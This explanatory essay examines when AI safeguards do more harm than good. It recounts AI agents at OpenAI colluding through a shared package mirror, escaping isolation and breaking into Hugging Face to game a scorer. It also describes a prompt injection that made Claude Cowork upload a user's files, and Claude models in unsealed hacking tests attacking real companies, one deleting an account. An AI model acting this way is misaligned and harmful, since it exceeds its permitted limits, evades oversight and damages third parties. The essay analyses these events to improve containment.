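# When AI safeguards turn harmful because the deployment has changed

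## What does it mean for a safeguard to turn harmful?

AI developers use safeguards such as cutting machines off from the internet, asking people to approve a model's actions, capping how much one account can do, and training models to refuse dangerous requests. Every safeguard depends on assumptions about who might cause harm and how, which developers often don't write down. When a model is used in a new setting, those assumptions can fail, and a safeguard that used to reduce harm may start to increase it. Other fields met this problem earlier, and the reinforced cockpit door in aviation is an unusually well documented case.

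### The cockpit door

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required large passenger aircraft to have cockpit doors that resist gunfire, grenade shrapnel and forced entry. To enter the cockpit of an Airbus A320, someone types a code on a keypad in the cabin, which sounds a buzzer in the cockpit for one second, and a pilot moves a switch to unlock the door. In case the pilots lose consciousness, an emergency code sounds the buzzer for 15 seconds and, if nobody in the cockpit reacts, unlocks the door for five seconds. A conscious pilot can refuse the emergency request by moving the switch to its lock position, which also disables the keypad for five minutes, and can do this again when the five minutes are up. Without that override, a hijacker who forced the code out of a flight attendant could walk in.

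On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf stepped out of the cockpit. Less than half a minute after the door closed, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The *Final Report* (2016) of BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator, reconstructs the next ten minutes from the flight recorders. There was one buzz from the keypad, four calls on the interphone, knocking, and then violent blows on the door, until the aircraft hit a mountainside in the Alps, killing all 150 people on board. BEA found no fault in any aircraft system that could have contributed to the crash, and the locked cockpit door had worked as designed, keeping the captain out.

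The assumption behind reinforced cockpit doors failed. BEA wrote that regulators had expected the threat to come from outside the cockpit and did not fully consider one from inside, either at the start or when they later refined the rules. They had some warning from a crash in Namibia in November 2013 that killed 33 people. The captain of the LAM Mozambique Airlines flight, alone in the cockpit, had set the autopilot to fly into the ground while someone knocked and called outside.

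BEA nevertheless recommended no change to the door. It considered fingerprint readers for the crew, a key that a departing pilot would carry out, and a door placed behind the lavatory so that pilots would never have to leave the protected area. It rejected them because each would have weakened security or cost money, and because it judged attacks from the cabin more threatening than a repeat of this accident. The door contributed to 150 deaths, but the investigators still judged it worth having. One disaster is reason to check whether a safeguard does more harm than good overall, but does not prove that it does. EASA's *Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, a study that consultants completed in September 2025 for the European Union's aviation safety agency, rated the door's effect on safety "high negative", to be weighed against a large benefit to security. The consultants also asked whether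 procedures from a time of much weaker passenger screening still suit today's threats.

Three days after the crash, EASA recommended a second safeguard to correct the first. Two authorised people would be in the cockpit at all times, with a flight attendant taking the place of any pilot who left. BEA thought that the attendant could open the door and that another person's presence might deter a suicidal pilot. It also pointed out that the rule lets one more person onto the flight deck, and that some earlier pilot suicides had happened with both pilots present. Airlines and crews were sceptical. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) covers nearly 3,800 responses, most of them from individual pilots. In a smaller sample that EASA balanced between airlines, authorities, unions and individuals, 165 of 268 respondents did not find the recommendation effective and appropriate, and 81 did. These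 figures count opinions rather than incidents, and EASA warned against treating them as representative, but in July 2016 it let each airline decide whether to follow the recommendation.

In May 2026, EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) reinstated the recommendation on the grounds that countries and airlines with such a policy had seen no new risk that outweighed the risk of a crew member being locked out. It also cited cases in which a pilot fell ill while alone at the controls. The central idea of the rule was much the same in 2015, 2016 and 2026, but the agency's information about its drawbacks and benefits had changed.

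### Four states and a sum

A *safeguard* is any measure, technical or human, meant to reduce harm from an AI system. Its *threat model* is a statement of who or what might cause harm, by what means and with what resources. The threat model behind the cockpit door included an armed stranger but not a hostile pilot. The *deployment context* is what a model can do, where it runs, who uses it and who can observe it. What a model can do depends partly on the tools and access it is given. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls things like internet access and the ability to run code "affordances", and treats them as one factor in how close a system comes to the ceiling of its capabilities. An *agent* is a model that takes a series of actions through tools, with little or no human input between them.

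When the deployment context changes, a safeguard may go on working, work less well, do nothing, or do harm. It is easy to run the last three together, since all of them are disappointing, but they call for different responses. A filter that catches half of what it used to catch is still a reason to be glad of the filter. The way to tell the states apart is to estimate the safeguard's *net effect* over some period:

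net effect = (harmful events × share stopped × harm of each) − harm added

"Harmful events" are those that would occur without the safeguard, and "harm added" covers the accidents, interruptions and new openings that the safeguard creates. A safeguard that works has a large positive net effect, and one that works less well has a smaller positive effect. If the net effect is negative, the safeguard adds more expected harm than it prevents, which is called *inversion*. A safeguard that stops no harmful events has a negative net effect if it adds even a little harm.

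Suppose a company lets an AI model work on its servers, with an automatic cut-off that ends the session whenever the model issues a command on a list of dangerous ones. In the first year, the model handles single commands while an engineer watches. Without the cut-off, it would do damage 100 times, at $10,000 each time. The cut-off stops 80 of these events, preventing $800,000 of damage. It also fires 200 times on harmless commands, and each false alarm causes a brief outage that costs $500, or $100,000 in all. The cut-off therefore saves the company a net $700,000 that year.

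In the second year, the same model runs long jobs overnight as an agent, and nobody changes the cut-off. Without the cut-off, the agent would again do damage 100 times, but now often through a series of commands that are not on the list. The cut-off therefore stops only 30 of these events and prevents $300,000 of damage. It also fires 250 times on harmless commands. Each time, it interrupts a job and leaves a database half converted, which costs $4,000, for a total of $1,000,000. The cut-off now does $700,000 more harm than it prevents.

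The fall in the share stopped was not enough by itself to make the cut-off harmful. If a false alarm had still cost $500, the cut-off would have been working less well but would still have been worth $175,000 a year. It does more harm than good only when a false alarm costs more than $1,200. The log recorded 280 interventions in both years.

All of these figures compare the cut-off with having no safeguard at all. Suppose the company could instead have run each job on a copy of its data and kept the result only after a check, and that this would have been worth $900,000 in the first year. The cut-off was then $200,000 worse than that alternative, even in the year when it worked well. Two people can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether the safeguard does harm, because one compares it with no safeguard and the other with the best one available. It makes sense to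 switch off a safeguard that is worse than none, but one that is worse only than the best alternative should be replaced, and kept on until then.

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that anyone assessing the release of a model should count only its *marginal risk*, meaning the risk beyond what existing models and other technology already pose. In earlier work with a larger group of colleagues, they found that the marginal risk of openly released models was low for automated searches for software flaws but substantial for sexual imagery made without the subject's consent.

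### Why nobody notices

When a safeguard turns harmful, the usual records don't show it. A log shows that the safeguard fired, and an auditor can confirm that it was switched on and that staff followed the procedure, but neither record shows what would have happened without it. The harm it adds also tends to appear elsewhere, as another team's outage or another company's breach. In the example, an auditor who compared the two years would find a stable and well-maintained control.

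Human oversight has the same weakness, according to the thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 to discuss agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) lists what an overseer needs to be more than nominal: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating a problem. Agents make each of these harder to provide. The overseer may see only the final output when the problem arose in an earlier step, another company may hold the logs, and the agent may act faster than anyone can review. Even then, the compliance file can be in order. This is expert judgement, not measurement, but the mechanism is clear enough.

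Overlapping safeguards can also hide losses. If two catch the same misbehaviour, a behavioural test gives the same result even after one disappears. *Masked Erosion* (2026) identifies this kind of loss in agents that modify themselves.

### How protection adds risk

The best-known account of where the formula's "harm added" comes from concerns armed guards at nuclear sites. After September 2001, American officials hurried to post more of them, and Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that the extra guards could increase the risks they were supposed to reduce. He gave three reasons, which the design researcher Don Norman illustrates with everyday cases in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004).

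Backups can all fail from the same cause. One DC-10 airliner had redundant hydraulic lines, but they ran through the same part of the fuselage, and a single accident cut every line. Guards can also fail together if one of them is working for the attackers, and each new recruit makes that more likely. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* gives the example of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. Her security unit kept its Sikh bodyguards after she ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984, and two of the bodyguards shot her that October.

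People also check less carefully when they know that others are checking, which Sagan calls shirking. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, and it still crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. In overcompensation, people who feel protected take greater risks, as when seat belts lead drivers to go faster. Norman adds a fourth mechanism. If a security measure gets in the way of the job, the most dedicated workers bypass it, for example by propping a locked door open with a waste basket.

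How much any of this matters depends on its strength, a point that the nuclear security scholar Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pressed in reply. In Sagan's model of shirking a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of everyone. Bunn tried a milder rule in which each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, and then by 0.95. If guards act independently and one success is enough, *n* guards who are each effective with probability *e* stop an attack with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which gives these results:

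| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's rule, the third guard does slight harm and the sixth is a catastrophe. Under the mildest rule, each added guard in this range helps. Nobody had public data to show which column resembles a real power plant, and Bunn concluded that Sagan's argument shows only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. A larger force can also reduce some risks, because it can post people in pairs and because one traitor among 20 guards matters far less than one among five. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Shared causes of failure made the system backfire,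 and shirking made it wasteful and aggravated the shared failures, but overcompensation did not make it backfire. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not which column resembles a real plant.

Bunn's deeper objection, which also bears directly on AI, was that a safeguard's effectiveness is undefined until someone specifies the attacker. A guard force that reliably beats three attackers may be hopeless against ten, so nuclear regulators write down a "design basis threat", the number and capability of attackers that a site must be able to defeat.

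Safeguards for AI systems add harm in at least two other ways. First, a barrier that keeps trouble out also makes it harder to see what is happening on the other side. In the consultants' study for EASA, 88% of the crew members surveyed agreed that the locked cockpit door reduces awareness between cockpit and cabin, though most rated the reduction as slight or moderate. Second, a protective measure often needs its own connections to fetch updates or pass on results, and everything behind the barrier then shares them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several American universities and other companies, mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents used such shared infrastructure to escape isolation and break into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

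### Three shifts in deployment

Three changes in how companies deploy AI models matter here: models now act as agents, run on machines their developers do not control, and serve many customers from shared systems.

Most existing safeguards assume that a person types a request, reads the answer and decides what to do next. Agentic deployment removes that person from most steps. It also makes it harder to fix permissions in advance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that a phone app has a fixed job, so its developer can list what it needs when the user installs it. An agent gets its job from a conversation, and the right permissions change as the work proceeds. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but not before "ping", which checks whether another machine responds. Malicious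 instructions hidden in a code file could get the agent to read secret keys and send them out inside the address lookup that ping triggers. The safeguard worked less well than its designers believed, but it had not turned harmful. Approval prompts can do harm if they arrive so often that people stop reading them.

Remote deployment, in which a model runs on infrastructure that its developer does not control or cannot observe, undermines the assumption that someone is monitoring how the model is used. Narayanan and Kapoor count the ability to monitor queries as a notable potential advantage of models that stay on their developer's servers. They think detecting misuse afterwards is far easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, while the model must judge each request in isolation. A developer that never sees the requests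 cannot detect misuse this way.

Multi-tenant deployment means serving many separate customers from shared machines or software. It puts two assumptions at risk, that each account represents a separate actor and that whatever happens to one customer doesn't affect the others. Someone with fifty accounts violates the first assumption. A fault in a shared component violates the second, and so does a safeguard that the provider applies to all customers, because its mistakes then affect them all at the same time.

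### Whom a safeguard was built for

Safety engineers have long assessed machines in the setting where people use them. For example, they assess whether a self-driving car is safe on certain roads and at certain speeds. Frontier AI researchers more often ask what a model might do in any setting, such as evade human control or explain how to build a bomb. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the first approach "downstream" and the second "upstream".

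Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is the best-known attack on relying too heavily on the upstream approach. They observe that the malicious part of a phishing email is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Similarly, nearly all questions about synthetic biology have innocent uses. They argue that because the model lacks the context to tell harmful requests from innocent ones, training it harder leads to both missed attacks and pointless refusals, and that defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model, in places like email scanners and lists of malicious addresses. Their claim is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that a model should refuse to produce some material, such as sexual images of children, because it is harmful however it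 is used. A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* accepts much of this but objects to blanket statements. It argues that some interventions belong in the model and some in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes skill. Given the exceptions that Narayanan and Kapoor allow, the two positions are closer than their titles suggest.

*AI Safeguards as Affordance Modulation* (2026) extends the argument to the safeguards themselves. It describes a safeguard as a property of the relationship between models, agents and environments. Its central term, the *embedded population assumption*, refers to the combination of agents and environment for which a safeguard was calibrated. The framework sorts safeguards into suppressive, frictional and allocative kinds, each of which typically fails in its own way. On a natural reading, a refusal is suppressive, a confirmation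 step is frictional and a quota is allocative. A stability condition determines when a safeguard holds as the population shifts. The paper contends that current safeguards assume a human population and that agentic deployment "categorically violates" this assumption.

The framework improves on the 2024 essay because, under it, moving a defence outside the model does not look like a solution in itself. An email scanner also has an embedded population, the senders and volume of mail its makers tuned it for, and agents that write a million distinct messages may fall outside that population. The framework also gives developers something definite to write down, much as the design basis threat does for a nuclear site.

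"Categorically" seems too strong, because a hard cap on what an account may spend works the same way whether a person or a program does the spending. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* builds on that possibility. It treats the model as an untrusted component and asks for limits that hold whatever the model does, so it assumes as little as possible about the population. It must still assume that the enforcing software works and that the written policy captures what people wanted. Knowing that an assumption has been violated also isn't enough to tell which of the four states a safeguard has reached. The assumption behind the cockpit door failed completely in March 2015, but BEA weighed the alternatives and recommended no change to the door.

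## Does cutting agents off from the internet still contain them?

Network isolation means cutting a system off from outside networks, and its strict form, an air gap, leaves no connection. Power plants and armies relied on it long before AI developers began using it to test models that can break into computers. Isolation rests on the assumptions that whatever is inside won't look for a way out, that the machines inside don't cooperate, and that each permitted connection serves only its stated purpose. These assumptions are safe enough for ordinary software such as a payroll program, which doesn't probe its own network or leave messages for other payroll programs.

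The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers identified in 2010, showed that attackers can cross an air gap. People carried it on USB sticks into Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, where the control computers had no internet connection, and it damaged centrifuges by changing their speed. Newer versions of the worm also spread between infected machines on the same local network. The plant still needed new files from outside, which gave the worm a way in. People had written Stuxnet for this one target and planned its route in advance, whereas at OpenAI in 2026 the software found its own way out without an outside attacker.

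### The package mirror

An agent that writes code needs software packages, ready-made components that programmers normally download from public registries on the internet. According to its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI didn't want its test agents to contact those registries directly, so it gave them a package mirror, an internal server that supplies packages to machines without internet access. The mirror ran Artifactory, a commercial product from JFrog, and supplied a stored copy of each requested package or fetched one from the internet. This reduced contact with the internet and made installation more reliable. OpenAI also wanted its network controls to show what a model was doing on the network.

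Cutting off the agents' direct internet access left the package mirror connected, though only to download packages, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes. Agents could also write to the mirror. Each agent had its own sandbox, but many logged in to the same mirror with the same credential, which let them store files as well as fetch packages. One agent could therefore leave a file for the others to read without breaking into anything.

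Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did with this. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that Artifactory doesn't keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see one another installing packages even before any of them tried to communicate.

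### Notes in May, an alert in June

On 8 May, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on Google Drive files the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to make the mirror fetch the files, and left a stray file on the mirror. On 12 May, another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note there that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In its recorded reasoning, the agent judged this unlikely to work. Within a day, other agents exploring the mirror found such notes and began adding their own, using the mirror as a message board.

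By 26 May, partly with information from the board, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the mirror. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access, but nobody closed the board. OpenAI started training a more persistent model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI. The new model could read messages that earlier models had left, because the mirror kept them after individual agents and training runs ended.

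On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the mirror while working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something in the research environment was scanning other machines. Responders traced the scanning to the test and found that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

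This was probably the best chance to prevent the attack, since the people on call had the essential facts two weeks before it. OpenAI doesn't explain why they gave the advice they did. They may have mistaken the alert for a normal result of the test, since a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have".

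Growing traffic from the agents crashed the mirror on 4 July. This time responders found an unauthorised user account and took the mirror offline. They revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the known route to administrator rights and brought up a fresh mirror on 6 July, which also wiped the board. But the leaders of this response didn't know about the board or understand the significance of agents talking to each other, even though colleagues had seen the board in May and again in June. Their fixes addressed the break-in, but agents could still write to a shared server when cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

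### The July attack

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each meant to work alone. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through the rebuilt mirror, and that day they set up a new message board. They could create folders with the permissions they needed to install packages, and they wrote their messages in the folder names. Within a few hours of the first message, over 50 agents had joined.

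Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public. Both models ran with some of their usual safeguards switched off for the test.

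Agents used the board mainly for the hardest tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. To pass a task, an agent has to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face because they might learn there how the scorer worked and so be able to trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

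On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Over the next three days, agents combined stolen access with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on 41 production servers, gain administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and download four private code repositories. They went from a single server to several clusters in less than 13 hours. Many of the agents stopped abruptly early on 12 July, apparently because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on the 13th.

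OpenAI noticed none of this while it was happening. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were gaining access to the company's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that they read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

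OpenAI only began stopping the tests on 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity on the mirror. When its staff contacted Hugging Face about credentials they had found in the agents' files, they learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists this delay of about a week among the main findings. The first public account (OpenAI, 2026), published on 21 July, still described the test environment as "highly isolated".

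### Many agents, one exit

Isolation is much weaker when the isolated agents can share what they find. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, but on average only two escape. If agents can leave each other notes, those two can show the way out to every agent that reads the notes. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a developer can't judge a sandbox by testing whether one agent gets out.

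Wijk and colleagues think the group reached goals that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Agents divided up the work, and one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Some agents close to the end of their computing budget agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but would help the others learn about the scorer. Of the 533 agents on the board during the main phase of the attack, more than 90% joined in, often after reasoning that it was outside their assignment. A few declined, including one that wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical".

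The researchers acknowledge limits to these findings. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them, and they found errors in its work. At least 7% of the transcripts contained small alterations that agents had made as experiments. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published text, although the researchers say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted. OpenAI also set the dates, and the questions it agreed with the researchers did not cover how well its safeguards worked. Nearly everything known about the safeguards therefore comes from OpenAI, which was already under investigation by Alabama's attorney general.

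### An approved address at Anthropic

In the Anthropic case, data could leave a sandbox without any agent breaking anything. Claude Cowork is an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the user's computer. The virtual machine could contact only the destinations on an allowlist, which had to include Anthropic's own service because Cowork doesn't function without it.

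*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security firm PromptArmor, demonstrated the problem in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release. A malicious document in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The filter let the files through because the destination was on its list of allowed destinations. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated."

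Anthropic used to treat the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but it now treats each entry as a grant of capabilities, because a program allowed to contact an address can use every function available there. In this case, those functions included uploads to anyone's account. Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a checkpoint inside the virtual machine. The checkpoint inspects traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. It has to be inside the virtual machine because requests from Cowork are indistinguishable from any other program's requests once they reach Anthropic's servers.

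Anthropic is generous to itself in classing this case as a risk it missed, because a researcher had reported the same route in October 2025, in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Anthropic first closed the report and then, on 30 October, said that it shouldn't have. The weakness remained in January. According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and advised users not to give the agent access to sensitive files. As at OpenAI, someone had seen the problem well before it became serious, but the company hadn't fixed it.

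The engineers at Anthropic also conclude that developers should be wary of components they build themselves, since their own filter failed while widely used virtual machines and similar tools held. OpenAI's case doesn't fit that lesson, because Artifactory is a commercial product. The mirror and the allowlist filter both took requests from inside the sandbox and passed some of them on to the outside, so each needed a way to tell what a request was for.

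None of this made Cowork's isolation harmful. Without an allowlist, the same malicious document could have sent the files to any address on the internet. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that asked for secret credentials, and Claude sent them out in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, there was no sign of an attack for the model to detect. Only limits on outgoing traffic and on the files Claude could access would have stopped it.

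But isolation created a problem for Cowork's business customers, because the virtual machine that contains Claude also keeps out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Was the mirror worse than open access?

At OpenAI, the barrier leaked, agents could meet through the mirror, and the company may have gone without other checks because it trusted the barrier. Only some of this counts as harm added by the safeguard.

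A network barrier that agents sometimes get through is still no worse than having no barrier, so the leak alone does not make it harmful. OpenAI's barrier did stop some attempts. On 9 July its network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, and the agent got out only by exploiting the mirror.

OpenAI's training runs also offer a comparison with open access. In May some agents were allowed to browse the web through a central service called WebCache. One of them used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. On 26 May others found six such credentials and used them to create a repository and set up a relay to other websites. These agents didn't have to break out of anything first, so open access seems unlikely to have protected Hugging Face. The comparison is loose, because WebCache had controls of its own and the agents were doing different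 work.

The message board is better evidence of added harm. Agents in separate sandboxes with no shared server would have had nowhere to write, and they could use the board without exploiting any security flaw. But the open internet also has plenty of places to write, and some agents that got out exchanged files through outside services. The mirror gave agents one obvious place to find each other, since every agent used it to install packages and notes stayed there for weeks.

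Isolation also gave the agents some of their motive. The agents that left the stray file and the first note on the mirror in May needed outside material they couldn't get. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more when tools or internet access were missing or broken, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. Isolation doesn't explain every case, since the agent that borrowed a credential on 13 May had web access and still couldn't find the file it was looking for.

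False confidence is harder to prove but may have done the most harm. OpenAI already ran monitors that read its models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had tuned the monitors with hindsight to recognise this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the on-call staff let the test continue.

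OpenAI's explanation for leaving the monitors off is that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal coding. It doesn't say that trust in the sandbox played a part, but it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, and Anthropic recommends monitoring less when containment is strong: "A tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight." That is reasonable if the perimeter holds. If it fails, the agent is no longer contained, and the developer has also given up oversight that could have detected the failure.

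On this evidence, the mirror was worse than OpenAI believed, but nobody has shown that it was worse than open internet access. It was almost certainly worse than stricter designs, such as installing packages before a test begins or giving each agent its own read-only copy, so it should be replaced rather than simply removed. The case that it was worse than open access would be stronger if OpenAI would have watched agents with open access more closely. The episode of 26 May is little evidence of that, since OpenAI mentions no alert about the agents that misused credentials through WebCache.

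A change in deployment contributed to the incident, though some security engineers doubt that it mattered much. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident a classic failure of separation, because every supposedly isolated agent could reach a shared package mirror with network access. Horatau points out that browser engineers have long assumed attackers will eventually get through a sandbox, and plan for it. This criticism of the design is right, but companies normally give their programmers a shared mirror, and it does little harm while the machines using it only install packages. It became a bad design when OpenAI connected thousands of agents trained to be persistent and asked them to find security flaws.

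### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI concludes that isolation remains "as vital as ever" but that no single control should count as fully robust. It wants several controls for each purpose, independent enough that an attacker has to defeat all of them. Independence is difficult to achieve, as the DC-10's hydraulic lines showed. The rebuild in early July replaced one Artifactory server with another in the same position, and agents got through it within two days.

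On 20 July OpenAI went further and blocked all outgoing traffic from the sandboxes, at least at first. It later removed Artifactory from the research environment. Under the new design, high-risk code runs in virtual machines behind two sets of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the larger cluster. OpenAI is adding protections to stop the code from changing those controls. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services so that none of them offers an easier route out, and it is testing the barriers continuously.

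OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. Responders are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A rule like this might have changed the outcome on 27 June, when responders knew an alert was genuine.

All this has delayed OpenAI's work. In late August some research was only slowly resuming, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had been trying to avoid such delays when it chose the mirror over a stricter design, balancing security against usefulness.

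Stronger isolation may also not work for long. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra called it a "losing battle" to concentrate only on securing test environments, because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will keep looking for holes. She wants developers to make models less inclined to cheat, under common, enforced rules. OpenAI is also training its models to stop and report when a task is broken, so the two may disagree only about how long better isolation will work.

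The new design still gives some agents access to web content. High-risk jobs get no direct or indirect path to the internet, but they may use a service that supplies stored copies where a particular job needs them. OpenAI can also let other research jobs fetch live pages through the service, case by case. By Anthropic's reasoning, permission to use the service grants everything an agent can accomplish through it. In May, what an agent could accomplish through WebCache included creating a repository with somebody else's credentials.

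## Can a test environment make a model's actions more dangerous?

Developers who trust a sandbox tend to relax other precautions inside it. When they test how well a model can hack, they routinely switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and they often tell the model that it is in a simulation with no internet connection. Both practices are sound as long as the sandbox is sealed. In 2026, models in such tests attacked real people and organisations. The connection to the internet was already open, so unlike the agents at OpenAI, these models didn't have to break out.

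### Two practices that depend on the seal

The standard test of hacking ability is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a machine to retrieve a flag. Since the instructions ask for an attack, a working filter blocks them. Anthropic later tried its public models' classifiers on three exercises that had gone wrong, and every classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments), probably because of the instructions alone. With the filters on, the test would mostly measure the filter instead of the model's hacking ability.

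Inside a sealed sandbox, a model without filters can attack only machines that the testers set up for that purpose, so the filters would have nobody to protect. If the sandbox is connected to the internet, the same capable model can attack other people's machines, and no filters limit which ones it targets. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic accepted that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

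Telling a model that everything is simulated changes how it interprets what it finds. Test networks contain realistic websites, accounts and staff, so the model can't tell from appearances whether a machine is a legitimate target. In a sealed exercise, being told that everything is simulated leads the model to the right conclusion. It has no internet access, so anything it can reach must be part of the exercise and therefore open to attack. If the internet is in fact reachable, the model applies the same reasoning from a false premise. It treats a stranger's server as a target and mistakes signs that the server is real for careful work by whoever built the exercise.

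Each practice also removes a backup for the other. When a single open connection undermined both, a filter could have stopped the model despite its mistake about its surroundings, or the model might have stopped on its own if it had known where it was.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. In August it found a fourth among runs the first search had missed. All four took place in exercises from one outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had written in each prompt that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The models ran without classifiers but kept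 their ordinary safety training.

Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its time unsuccessfully attacking the fictional company in its exercise, then came across a real company with almost the same name. In four runs it broke into that company's systems, took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data. In the most aggressive run it also deleted a user's account. It wrote in its reasoning that the website and users were real, but it continued.

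An internal research model's target machine shut down after 24 hours, as configured. The model searched for the machine, reached the internet and ran a long series of tests to find out whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a complete replica, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's systems. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

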